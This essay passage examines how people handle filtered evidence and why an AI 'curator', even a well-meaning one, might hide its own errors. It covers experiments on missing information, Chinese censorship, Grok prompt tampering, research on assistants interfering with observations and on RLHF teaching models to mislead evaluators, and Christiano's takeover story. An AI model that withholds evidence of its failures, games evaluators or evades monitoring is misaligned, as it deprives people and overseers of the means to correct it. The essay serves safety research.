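The people in these examples had only a few possible filters to consider and could do the arithmetic. In the essay *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that in general no computer could do it. He imagines a listener who hears a speaker assert one sentence after another, and shows that the listener can't have all of the following:

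- A rich set of hypotheses about the speaker. For any list of sentences that a computer program could produce, the listener gives some probability, however small, to the speaker producing it.
- A belief that the speaker is honest. The listener must consider a sentence at least as likely to be true as the speaker is to say it.
- Minimal consistency. The listener never gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
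- Computable beliefs. A program could calculate any of the listener's probabilities as accurately as anyone wanted.

To see why, suppose the speaker recites, one after another, the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, which are all the statements that follow from a standard set of axioms. The listener has a rich set of hypotheses, so it gave this possibility some probability from the start. As the recital continues, the alternatives lose probability, and the listener eventually becomes at least 90 per cent sure that the speaker will recite every theorem.

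Because the listener believes the speaker is honest, it must give every theorem a probability of at least 90 per cent, including theorems it hasn't heard yet. It must also give any sentence that the axioms refute a probability of at most 10 per cent, since the negation of that sentence is a theorem.

If the listener's beliefs were computable, someone could write a program that calculated the listener's probability for any sentence of arithmetic to within a few percentage points, then output "yes" if the result was above half and "no" otherwise. The program would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. But logicians have proved that no program can do this, assuming that the axioms don't contradict each other. The listener therefore can't have all four properties.

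The speaker in this proof follows a simple program, which the listener could run to predict each sentence before hearing it. The hard part is making beliefs about what the speaker will say fit with beliefs about what is true. So the proof doesn't depend on the speaker being more capable than the listener, and it doesn't show how much worse things get when the speaker is more capable.

Demski keeps the mathematics informal and acknowledges that he lacks a practical example of the failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to his essay, offers one in which news sources belong to two camps, each trying to persuade us, and we don't know how reliable any source is. If one camp persuades us, we will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. If the other camp had persuaded us, we would have found the reverse. Both camps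 contain some reliable sources that accurately report a selected part of the truth. This looks more like the problem of drug reports that pass through a filter of unknown strictness than like a shortage of computing power.

Demski's result rules out a perfect general method of allowing for filters, but not good approximations. If a listener considers only a handful of policies instead of the rich set of hypotheses, as in the drug calculations, a pocket calculator can handle the arithmetic. The danger is that the curator's real policy may not be among that handful.

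A more capable curator would make that danger worse, though this argument goes beyond what Demski proved. Its policy might be too complicated for people to think of. It could also predict how they would allow for the policies they did think of. If it knew they expected about ten reports from a safe drug, it could send about ten, with the natural year-to-year variation they would look for.

### The price of general suspicion

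People who can't work out the filter could trust everything from the curator less. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against going too far with this, because "that argument was filtered" can be an excuse for ignoring any argument you dislike. If you already know a dispute well, you probably know the best points on your own side, and a good point from the other side should still count. But he thinks people should be wary when they are new to a subject and have heard only one side. Patients who learned about a new drug entirely from the curator would be in that position, so some suspicion would be reasonable.

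Suspicion also makes a curator's true statements less convincing. Suppose a sound curator calls a drug safe 95 per cent of the time when it is safe and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. A patient who started with even odds would become 95 per cent confident that the drug is safe after hearing the curator say so. Now suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the curator would call the drug safe whether or not it is. She would then become only 80 per cent confident. If she thinks that chance is 50 per cent, she would become only 65 per cent confident.

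She is right to be less confident, given what she knows. But if the curator is sound, she may turn down a drug that would have helped her. The curator can't fix this by repeating that the drug is safe or sending more reports that say so, because she would expect a faulty curator to do the same.

General suspicion also doesn't help her notice when something goes wrong. If the manufacturer took over the curator and the reports looked the same afterwards, she would have no reason to become more suspicious. The level of suspicion that was excessive while the curator was sound might then be too low.

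## Do people notice when information is withheld from them?

A doctor who has read ten reports about a drug can allow for the twenty she hasn't read only if she considers that they might exist. Experiments can measure how often people consider that information might be missing, because the experimenter knows what each participant didn't see.

### Numbers left off the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid volunteers in a laboratory at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each volunteer saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others to make three. It did not show the remaining numbers.

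Volunteers had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Someone who had guessed "above 100" could therefore work out that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, and count it as 70, their average.

The main group had 74 people. A control group of 38 saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one. Both groups had the same information, but only the main group had to remember that some numbers were missing.

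In one round, the main group saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while 50 and 90 stayed hidden. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 lowers the average to 110, which happened to be exactly right. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the main group. Over all eight rounds, the main group's answers were on average about halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers.

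Few people partly allowed for the missing numbers, though. Enke ran the task in three versions and found 150 people whose answers were not close to those correct reasoning would give. Of these, 51 ignored the missing numbers entirely. Among the participants who used a consistent method, 87 per cent either allowed for the missing numbers exactly or didn't allow for them at all.

Many of Enke's participants apparently never thought about the missing numbers. The arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because almost 80 per cent got it right when he asked them directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100. People also made the same error when the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so they weren't just confused by the selection rule.

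When Enke added a one-line hint telling people to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown, the average error fell from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is correct reasoning and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers completely. Making the sums easier also reduced errors, even when filling in the missing numbers was no easier than before, probably because people had more attention to spare. Telling people the right answer after each of several practice rounds made no difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants also saw what two other people had answered, and most of them stuck to their own estimate.

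These participants had advantages that people who rely on a curator would lack. They knew the rule and how many numbers were missing, and they earned more for being accurate. People would probably do worse without these advantages, although the experiment can't show how much worse. It also can't show how people treat a source they already distrust, since nobody had a reason to distrust the computer. A patient who suspects the curator might think about missing reports all the time and overestimate how many there are.

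### Silence from someone with a motive

The disclosure theorem from the previous section holds only if the audience treats silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender has private information and can disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver guesses what it is. The sender does better when the guess is high, while the receiver does better when it is accurate.

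Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. If the theorem described real people, they would have ended up disclosing nearly everything. Withholding benefited senders because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was left out. Senders seem to have known this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

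So ordinary people playing against strangers were able to predict how much information they could get away with withholding. A superintelligence could presumably predict this better, and for each person separately.

The receivers lacked scepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be sceptical of silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. Feedback didn't help Enke's participants, but they had only a few practice rounds, and the feedback told them the right answer without telling them why theirs was wrong. In both experiments, the feedback came from an experimenter who knew the truth and had no reason to hide it. Patients who never learn what was in the withheld reports don't get this kind of practice.

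### Records of what other people chose

Records can be selective even when nobody intends to hide anything. Someone deciding whether to open a restaurant, for example, can look at existing restaurants, which are the ones somebody thought worth opening. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, used an investment game to study this problem.

Each project in the game depends on three ten-sided dice and succeeds if they add up to at least 22. An investor sees only one of the dice before deciding. In the rounds with higher stakes, investing costs €1 and a successful project pays €3.40. If the visible die shows $s$, the chance of success is

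$$\frac{s^2-s}{200}.$$

With an 8, this is 28 per cent, so investing returns about 95 cents on average and loses money. With a 9, it is 36 per cent, so investing is worthwhile. Someone who cares only about average earnings should therefore invest only on a 9 or a 10, which comes up 20 per cent of the time.

Investors could also look at records of past projects, but the records covered only projects that somebody had chosen to invest in after seeing a different die. Suppose those earlier investors accepted every project where the die they saw showed 6 or more. Among the recorded projects where a new investor's own die showed an 8, half would have succeeded. If the new investor assumed that all projects with an 8 succeeded at that rate, they would expect €1.70 back for each euro invested, but the true expected return is 95 cents.

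The laboratory experiment had 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups. All of them knew exactly how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the records. The groups differed in what the records contained.

| What the records contained | How often people invested in the last five rounds |
|---|---|
| All projects | 28% |
| Only projects that others chose, after seeing a different die | 36% |
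| The same, but one of the others was a computer that saw all three dice | 42% |
| Only projects that others chose, after seeing the same die | 29% |

People invested more than 20 per cent of the time even with complete records, perhaps because they enjoyed investing. They invested even more often when the records left out rejected projects, but this increase disappeared when everyone judged projects by the same die. In that case, the records for an 8 contain only projects that someone accepted on an 8, and these succeed no more often than other projects with an 8.

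The third row is the most troubling for a curator because the computer never invested in a failure, which made the records look better and misled the people who relied on them even more. A skilful filter can mislead people more than a clumsy one if they forget it is there. Suppose a curator very reliably removes unsound treatments from circulation. People who see only the remaining treatments would find that nearly all of them work, and might conclude that new treatments are generally safe. They would then have little reason to ask about the one the curator got wrong.

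Barron and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 1,000 people each made the decision once. To separate people's beliefs from their taste for risk, they had each person choose among lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries used the true odds of the investment game, and another used the odds that a naive reader would infer from the records. In the core version, with 202 people, 47 per cent invested in the game exactly as often as in the naive lotteries. Another 8 per cent were between the two sets, and 25 per cent invested even more than the naive odds would justify. So about 80 per cent were at least partly naive.

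The records may not have caused all of this, because people in the core version's setting also invested too much when they had no records. But when the researchers lowered the threshold for success from 22 to 17, people without records behaved more sensibly, while 79 per cent of those with records were still classed as at least partly naive.

In this experiment, leading questions about the problem made no difference, and neither did a second table showing how many projects earlier investors had taken up. Using two dice instead of three helped. Enke's hint probably worked because his participants could easily correct the error once they noticed it, whereas the investors would have had to work out the odds for three dice. If so, a warning that information is missing helps most when people can easily reconstruct what it was. People are unlikely to reconstruct the evidence about a superintelligence's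 mistake as easily as the missing 70 in Enke's experiment.

### Censorship that people could get around

These experiments lasted an afternoon at most and had little at stake. Chinese internet censorship has affected hundreds of millions of people over many years, and researchers have studied what happens when it is lifted.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment with university students in Beijing, which is outlined in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Between 2015 and 2017, the experiment randomly assigned 1,400 students either to keep using the censored internet or to receive free access to the uncensored one. It also encouraged some of those with access by sending them newsletters about sensitive news and paying them small amounts to visit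 the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Free access alone didn't lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. A Chinese-language blog post, *媒體審查真的有助於威權統治嗎* (2021), quotes what appear to be the paper's figures. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points, or 25 per cent, more likely to activate the tool, which implies that roughly 70 per cent of them activated it, compared with 56 per cent of students who had access but no encouragement. Yet the students without encouragement spent virtually no time on foreign news sites during the experiment.

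Fear could explain some of this, but small payments and a newsletter wouldn't have removed a serious fear of punishment. It seems more likely that the students didn't expect to find anything they wanted. Their interest grew once they had read some of it, and Chen and Yang report that temporary encouragement led to a lasting increase in how much sensitive information students sought out.

The students' views changed too. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they knew more about current events, were more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan on leaving China. A summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, says that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes.

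The students passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put the low demand and weak spread into a simple model, and conclude that the censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. A single independent channel is therefore not enough to expose a curator's faults unless people use it and tell others what they find. Yang concluded that "we need to tell people where to look", which is hard when nobody outside the filter knows there is anything to find.

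Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied a case where people behaved very differently. In September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Millions of people in mainland China had been using it, mostly for photographs unrelated to politics. The block led millions of users to get virtual private networks to keep using it.

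The same software opened everything else the government had blocked, so its attempt to hide pictures of Hong Kong gave people who weren't very interested in politics access to political material as well. New users joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia, followed Chinese activists and discussed the protests.

The students and the Instagram users lived under the same censors, but the Instagram users knew what they had lost because they had been using it the day before. The students had mostly grown up without foreign news sites, so they had no habit of reading them. On this evidence, people notice when they lose something they use but tend not to notice the lack of something they have never had. A curator that withheld very little at first and slowly withheld more would cause few sudden losses for people to react to, and one that had filtered everything since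 they were children would cause almost none.

Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that most Chinese censorship makes information inconvenient to get, not impossible. She compares this to a tax on information. A page loads slowly, a search returns the sensitive result far down the list, or a link doesn't work. Anyone who cares enough can get past these obstacles, but most people are busy and read something else.

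An outright ban is much easier to recognise as censorship than a page that loads slowly. People can infer from a ban that the government has something to hide, and they may become angry enough to look for it. A slow page could be the fault of the network, so people have less reason to resent it or even to suspect censorship. This is another case of the innocent silence discussed earlier.

Censorship that only makes information inconvenient to reach still lets determined people find it, and some of them are journalists and academics who might tell others. Chinese censors accept this because few people are that determined. A superintelligent curator might not have to accept it if it could tell who was likely to keep looking and what else would satisfy them.

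### A government misled by its own reports

Censorship can also keep information from the people who impose it. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao Zedong's government moved Chinese peasants into large communes and demanded enormous increases in grain production. Local officials won praise for reporting huge harvests and risked being denounced for reporting ordinary ones, so they exaggerated. Their superiors often added to the figures before passing them up.

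China's government first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but later revised the figure to about 200 million. The state decided how much grain to take based on what it believed the countryside was producing. According to official statistics published much later, the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959, and the state took roughly 40 per cent of it, up from about a quarter in 1957. This left many villages without enough to eat.

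In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the exaggerated reports. Mao treated the letter as an attack and removed Peng from office, and a campaign followed against officials who shared Peng's doubts. After that, officials who knew that people were starving had even more reason to keep quiet. When a government punishes people for reporting bad news, they report less of it, so the government can no longer learn much from hearing only good news.

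*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The estimates differ partly because many deaths went unrecorded, so demographers had to infer them from later censuses and assumptions about the normal death rate.

False reports were only part of the cause. Meng and colleagues found that rural death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect. They attribute this to a procurement system that based each region's quota on its expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive regions, and couldn't adjust when the harvest turned out to be smaller. Under such a system, even honest reports could have come too late to help, so the government might have detected the problem without being able to correct it.

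The villagers knew they were starving, but they couldn't tell whether the whole country was short of food, because officials had falsified the figures that would have shown it.

The economist Amartya Sen generalizes from this famine in *Development as Freedom* (1999). He argues that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, and gives much of the credit to a free press. Newspapers report early on that people are going hungry, which alerts both the government and voters, so a government that does nothing can expect to lose the next election. India had repeated famines under British rule and has had none on that scale since independence, even though it remained very poor for decades.

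Critics question whether democracies have avoided famine as consistently as Sen claims. *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (Rubin, 2009) examines food crises under elected governments, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders of Sen can answer that these were not full famines, or that the governments were not fully functioning democracies. But the more cases they exclude this way, the less Sen's claim rules out. It is also hard to separate the effect of a free press from the effects of elections, railways, foreign aid and other factors that tend to accompany it.

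Sen has pointed out a limit to what the Indian press achieved. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China and calculated that India's higher rate meant more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused. Indian newspapers reported sudden starvation well but were much less good at reporting steady undernourishment, which was never news on any particular day and showed up in statistics that few people looked at. A curator that allowed an open press would probably still benefit from this uneven coverage, since a small increase in a drug's risk is much more like undernourishment than like a famine.

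### Altered instructions in an AI system

In several episodes in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, or someone working for it, had changed what its chatbot Grok told people on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok receives standing written instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't normally see.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts so that outsiders could inspect them. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and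 said that the faulty code had been live for 16 hours.

People noticed the May and July changes from the replies alone, because a chatbot that answers a question about baseball with a comment on South African farmers is obviously malfunctioning. The February change was an omission, which is closer to what a curator would do. Someone who asked Grok who spread misinformation and got an answer without Musk's name could easily have noticed nothing wrong. Users caught it because the instruction appeared in the part of its reasoning that Grok displayed.

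Something similar happened with a later version, Grok 4, in July. When people asked for its opinion on the war in Gaza, its visible list of searches showed that it was looking up Musk's posts about it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in the prompt to do so. Reading the prompt would therefore not have revealed this behaviour, and neither would reading most of the answers.

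These cases don't show that outsiders usually catch such changes, because we only know about the changes that somebody caught. Treating them as typical would be selection neglect, like judging projects only by the ones that people chose to invest in. If xAI's account is right, the cases do show that someone inside a company can, without its approval, alter what an AI tells a very large number of people.

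Noticing a mistake can also change how much people rely on a system afterwards. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also watched it outperform a human forecaster. Both sets of experiments used simple forecasting tools. People may more readily forgive a conversational system, because it can explain an error or apologise for it.

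Together, the two results suggest that people start out fairly trusting and lose trust when they see mistakes, sometimes more than they should. This loss of trust gives a curator's users some protection as long as the mistakes are visible, but it also gives a curator whose goal is to stay useful a reason to be cautious about revealing them.

### What carries over to a superintelligence

In each case where people discovered what had been withheld, somebody or something was outside the filter's control. Foreign companies ran Instagram and the virtual private networks. Refugees who reached Hong Kong described the famine, and demographers abroad later studied census figures that the Chinese government had chosen to release. Grok's users could compare its answers with those of other chatbots and with newspapers that Musk didn't own. If a curator controlled everyone's information, no foreigners,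 exiles or rivals would be outside its control.

Human censors also make clumsy mistakes. They blocked Instagram overnight when slowing it gradually would have provoked fewer people, and whoever changed Grok's prompt in May did it so crudely that strangers noticed the same day. A superintelligence could avoid such mistakes, so the fact that people caught these is weak evidence that they would catch a more careful censor.

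The failures apply more readily to a superintelligent curator. Enke's participants overlooked missing numbers even though nobody was trying to deceive them and they had been told the rule. The students in Beijing ignored foreign news that they could easily access. People would be at least as likely to overlook what a more capable curator withheld, unless it deliberately reminded them of what they weren't seeing. Enke's one-line hint suggests that such reminders would help, but people would depend on the curator to keep providing them.

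## Why might a well-meaning curator withhold evidence of its own faults?

Someone who has captured a curator obviously wants to hide the takeover. But a curator that wants only to help people might hide evidence of its faults too, by reasoning like this:

1. People do better when they follow the curator than when they rely on their own judgement.
2. News of the curator's errors makes people follow it less, even where it is right.
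3. So people do better if the curator withholds the news.

The curator in this argument isn't protecting itself. It values people's trust only because trust leads them to take good advice.

Some invented figures show how the argument can work. Suppose the curator advises patients on 1,000 drugs and is right about 990 of them. Patients who made up their own minds would be right about 900. Evidence then appears that the curator is wrong about one drug. If the news gets out, patients stop misusing that drug, but they also start ignoring the curator's advice on 50 others. Their accuracy on those 50 falls from 99 to 90 per cent, so they get 4.5 more of them wrong on average. If every drug counts equally, the news does more harm than good. It would do more good than harm only if patients ignored the advice on 11 or fewer other drugs.

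People may well overreact in this way, as they did in the experiments on algorithm aversion. But losing trust in the curator does harm only where the curator is right, so relying on it less is sometimes the right response. If the curator misjudged the drug because it misunderstands how the disease damages the liver, it has probably misjudged other drugs for the same disease, and patients are right to doubt its advice on those.

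The claim that people do better by following the curator is also only true on average. It is false for the drug the curator got wrong, so it can't justify keeping patients on that drug. A curator that has recognised its error could change its advice without mentioning the error. Patients would get the correction and keep their trust, which looks better than announcing the error or leaving the advice unchanged. But people who had already taken the drug wouldn't know to have their livers tested, unless the curator invented another reason for the test. The curator also can't correct errors it hasn't recognised. In our example, the side-effect reports look to it like misleading evidence against a sound judgement.

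Suppose the curator is less reliable than it thinks. It believes it is right about 990 drugs but is right about only 850, fewer than patients would get right alone. When patients ignore its advice on 50 drugs, they now get 2.5 more of them right.

| | Curator right about 990 drugs | Curator right about 850, but believes 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the one drug | +1 | +1 |
| Ignoring advice on 50 others | −4.5 | +2.5 |
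| Real effect of the news | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| Effect the curator expects | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Both curators make the same calculation and withhold evidence of their own faults. The unreliable one reasons correctly, but from a false belief about itself, and the evidence it withholds would help show that the belief is false.

A curator that hides one error to protect people's trust also has the same reason to hide the next. Even after a hundred hidden errors, people trust it as much as they did at the start.

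### An assistant that shares the human's goals

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI with the right goals would sometimes choose to hide things. The paper analyzes a mathematical game between a human and an AI assistant. Both receive the same reward, so the assistant shares the human's goals by definition, but only the human knows exactly what she wants. Each sees only part of the world, and their actions can change both the world and what the other sees.

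An action counts as observation interference if the assistant had another action available with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but which would have told the human more. To say that one signal tells her more than another, Emmons and colleagues use a standard definition. Let $P(\cdot\mid s)$ be the chances of the various observations when the world is in state $s$, and let $\hat P(\cdot\mid s)$ be the chances under a different action. Then $\hat P$ is at most as informative as $P$ if there is a procedure $F$, possibly involving chance, such that

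$$X\sim P(\cdot\mid s)\;\Rightarrow\;F(X)\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

For example, someone with a full list can shorten it by crossing out entries, but someone with only the shortened list can't recover the missing entries.

In one example, an assistant reveals its own failures. It tries to install software on a remote computer, and the installation succeeds half the time. The computer keeps no record unless the assistant switches logging on. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though half the time this will reveal that it failed.

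A small change to this example, which is not in the paper, captures the paternalist argument. Suppose a human who sees a failure message stops using the assistant for the rest of the day, and that its help would have been worth $L$. With logging on, she gets $0.5(1+L)$ on average. With logging off, she gets $L$. So the assistant does better by hiding its failures whenever $L$ is greater than 1, and its reason to hide them gets stronger as its help becomes more valuable.

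Emmons and colleagues identify three incentives for an assistant to interfere. One arises when the assistant has information that the human lacks. For example, suppose she wants to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips, and asks her computer which of ten versions are available. Only some of those available will work with her other software. The assistant has the compatibility information but can't speak to her. It can only remove entries from the list, so it removes every incompatible version, and any version she then picks will work. If five versions were available and two were compatible, a random pick from the full list would work only 40 per cent of the time.

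The assistant has hidden true information, yet a human who knows its policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because she can infer which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore separate interference by single actions from interference by a whole policy. They prove that the human and the assistant can always do as well as possible without policy-level interference. The assistant doesn't need to interfere through single actions either if it has no private information or can send the human messages freely.

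It is a strong assumption that communication takes no time or effort, since people need time to read and much of what a superintelligence knew could be hard to explain. But "I was wrong about this drug" is a short message that patients could easily understand. The CUDA example gives a curator a reason to simplify its medical knowledge, but little reason to hide an error.

An assistant may also have an incentive to distort what a human sees so that it can learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about which company made the processor. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which company she prefers. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches what she picks, because it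 will later choose a computer for her. Getting that later choice right is worth 10, while her own choice now is worth at most 1. This goes beyond withholding evidence, because the assistant shows her an option that doesn't exist.

This trick is unnecessary if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, or if she uses her choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". People are unlikely to use such a code without agreeing on it beforehand. A curator could ask patients how much risk they would accept, but asking about every decision would soon become tiresome.

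The incentive closest to paternalism comes from human error. Suppose a human chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary would tell her which is better, and a long manual page would also tell her by how much. Emmons and colleagues assume that she sometimes makes mistakes, choosing each setting with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is its expected value to her and $\beta$, which they set to 1, measures how reliably she chooses.

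After reading the summary, she thinks the better setting is worth 4 on average. She picks it with probability $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or about 98 per cent, and gets 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the difference is 7, but when it is only 1 she chooses correctly just 73 per cent of the time. Her average is then

$$\frac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}+\frac12\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.86.$$

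So the assistant gives her the summary. Neither of them knows anything the other doesn't, so better communication wouldn't remove this incentive. It would disappear if the human always chose the better option, since extra information could then do her no harm. For a single decision, it also disappears if she chooses almost at random (very low $\beta$), because more information then never makes her worse off on average. But for every positive $\beta$, Emmons and colleagues can construct a game in which the best assistant interferes.

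The summary improves her result by less than 2 per cent, and she never learns how much the choice mattered. This does not count as a loss in the model, because she makes only one decision and has no need to check the assistant. A patient who hears only that a drug is "better" does not get the numbers needed to find out that the curator got the comparison wrong.

Emmons and colleagues simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a human who was choosing one. Each product's value was the sum of two qualities. The human could see one quality of every product, and the assistant could see the other quality of some products. When the assistant saw nothing that the human didn't, hiding products only made the results worse. The best number to hide rose as the assistant saw more. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in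 effect made the choice for the human.

A superintelligent curator would know far more than people do and might judge them to be very error-prone. In this simulation, both factors would give the assistant more reason to hide information. The simulation is a game with five products, so applying its results to a whole society is extrapolation. But the assistant in the game has no hidden motive, and it still does best by taking over the decision if the human is unreliable enough.

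Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because of the calibration result mentioned earlier, which holds when the human knows the assistant's policy. If the policy changes between rounds, she needs to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes. The result also holds if she only has a probability for each possible policy, as long as those probabilities are calibrated.

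For people who depend on a curator, this would mean knowing how likely it was to be faulty and how it would filter information if it were. The model can't be used to estimate that likelihood, because its assistant always has the human's goals, which rules out value drift and capture.

### Systems trained on human approval

Developers don't know how to write human goals into an AI directly, so they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a system's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer. The system is therefore rewarded for what people approve of, which isn't always what is good for them.

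The difference matters most when evaluators can't see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave the first mathematical treatment of what happens then. Earlier work had touched on the problem, in a case where evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. In the model of Lang and colleagues, $G$ is the true value of what the system did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value that the evaluator would expect it to have, given the part she saw. She can go wrong in two directions:

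$$E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

$E^+$ measures how much the evaluator overestimates the result, and $E^-$ measures how much she underestimates it. RLHF pushes the system towards a high $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to the evaluator with the policy that really is best. If each is best only by its own standard, and the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator sees, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means raising her overestimation while looking better than the truly best policy. Overjustification means lowering her underestimation while making the real result worse. A PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole hour's meeting on last week's work, which leaves the supervisor very well informed but leaves no time to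 plan what comes next.

Their example of deceptive inflation also involves installing CUDA. The evaluator reads a log of the system's work. The system can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the system skipped the installation or hid a failed one. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the system to hide its errors. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the system switched between hiding and not hiding exactly where the theory predicted.

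In a nearly identical installation task, Emmons and colleagues' assistant switched logging on. That assistant maximises how well things really go for the human, whereas Lang and colleagues' system maximises how well things seem to go.

Developers can improve training by accounting for what the evaluator couldn't see. This correction produced the right behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary training had led to the wrong behaviour. In the fourth, the system kept hiding errors because the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to determine what she wanted. As in the calibration result, the gap between real and apparent value disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the system's exact policy, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

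Experiments with real people soon followed, though their results are disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The trained models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use.

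In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they call major bugs in the original study's code. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that more than 85 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to find the answer. A model that can't find the right answer can improve its ratings only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one version of the task and used a newer model, training made the answers more accurate instead of more misleading. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

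The incentive is well established in theory, but this experiment is weak evidence of how strong it is in ordinary training. The correction suggests that systems may learn to mislead mainly when being right is hard. A superintelligence would easily be right on most questions, but it would still have an incentive to mislead about those it had already got wrong, because people would approve of it less if they knew the truth.

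A curator that hides errors to help people may look the same from outside as one that hides them to win approval. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that future assistants might interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons. A patient who learned that reports were missing would still have to work out why the curator had withheld them.

### Looking good in hindsight

Evaluators might do better if they waited to see what happened. *RLHS* (2025) proposes training systems on judgements people make after seeing simulated consequences. A shopping assistant that recommends the wrong product could then lose the approval it gained by sounding helpful. This should discourage mistakes that soon become visible, but it depends on people seeing the real consequences.

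The alignment researcher Paul Christiano extended this to a whole society in a 2021 story. Machines run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and people can no longer follow how the machines do it, so they judge them by results. Early on, the failures are visible. An automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the machines running a factory conspire with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still report that all is well.

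People sensibly punish fraud whenever it comes to light, even much later, and they install more cameras and audit the auditors. The machines learn to avoid anything that people will eventually discover and dislike. For a long time, this makes life better and safer. But machines increasingly build and maintain the cameras and records too, and people understand less and less of what these are for. People also train watchdog systems to warn of danger, but eventually can't tell a justified warning from an invented one. In the end, the machines seize the sensors and replace the data with permanent good news. People are dead or powerless by then, but every measure the machines were trained on is perfect.

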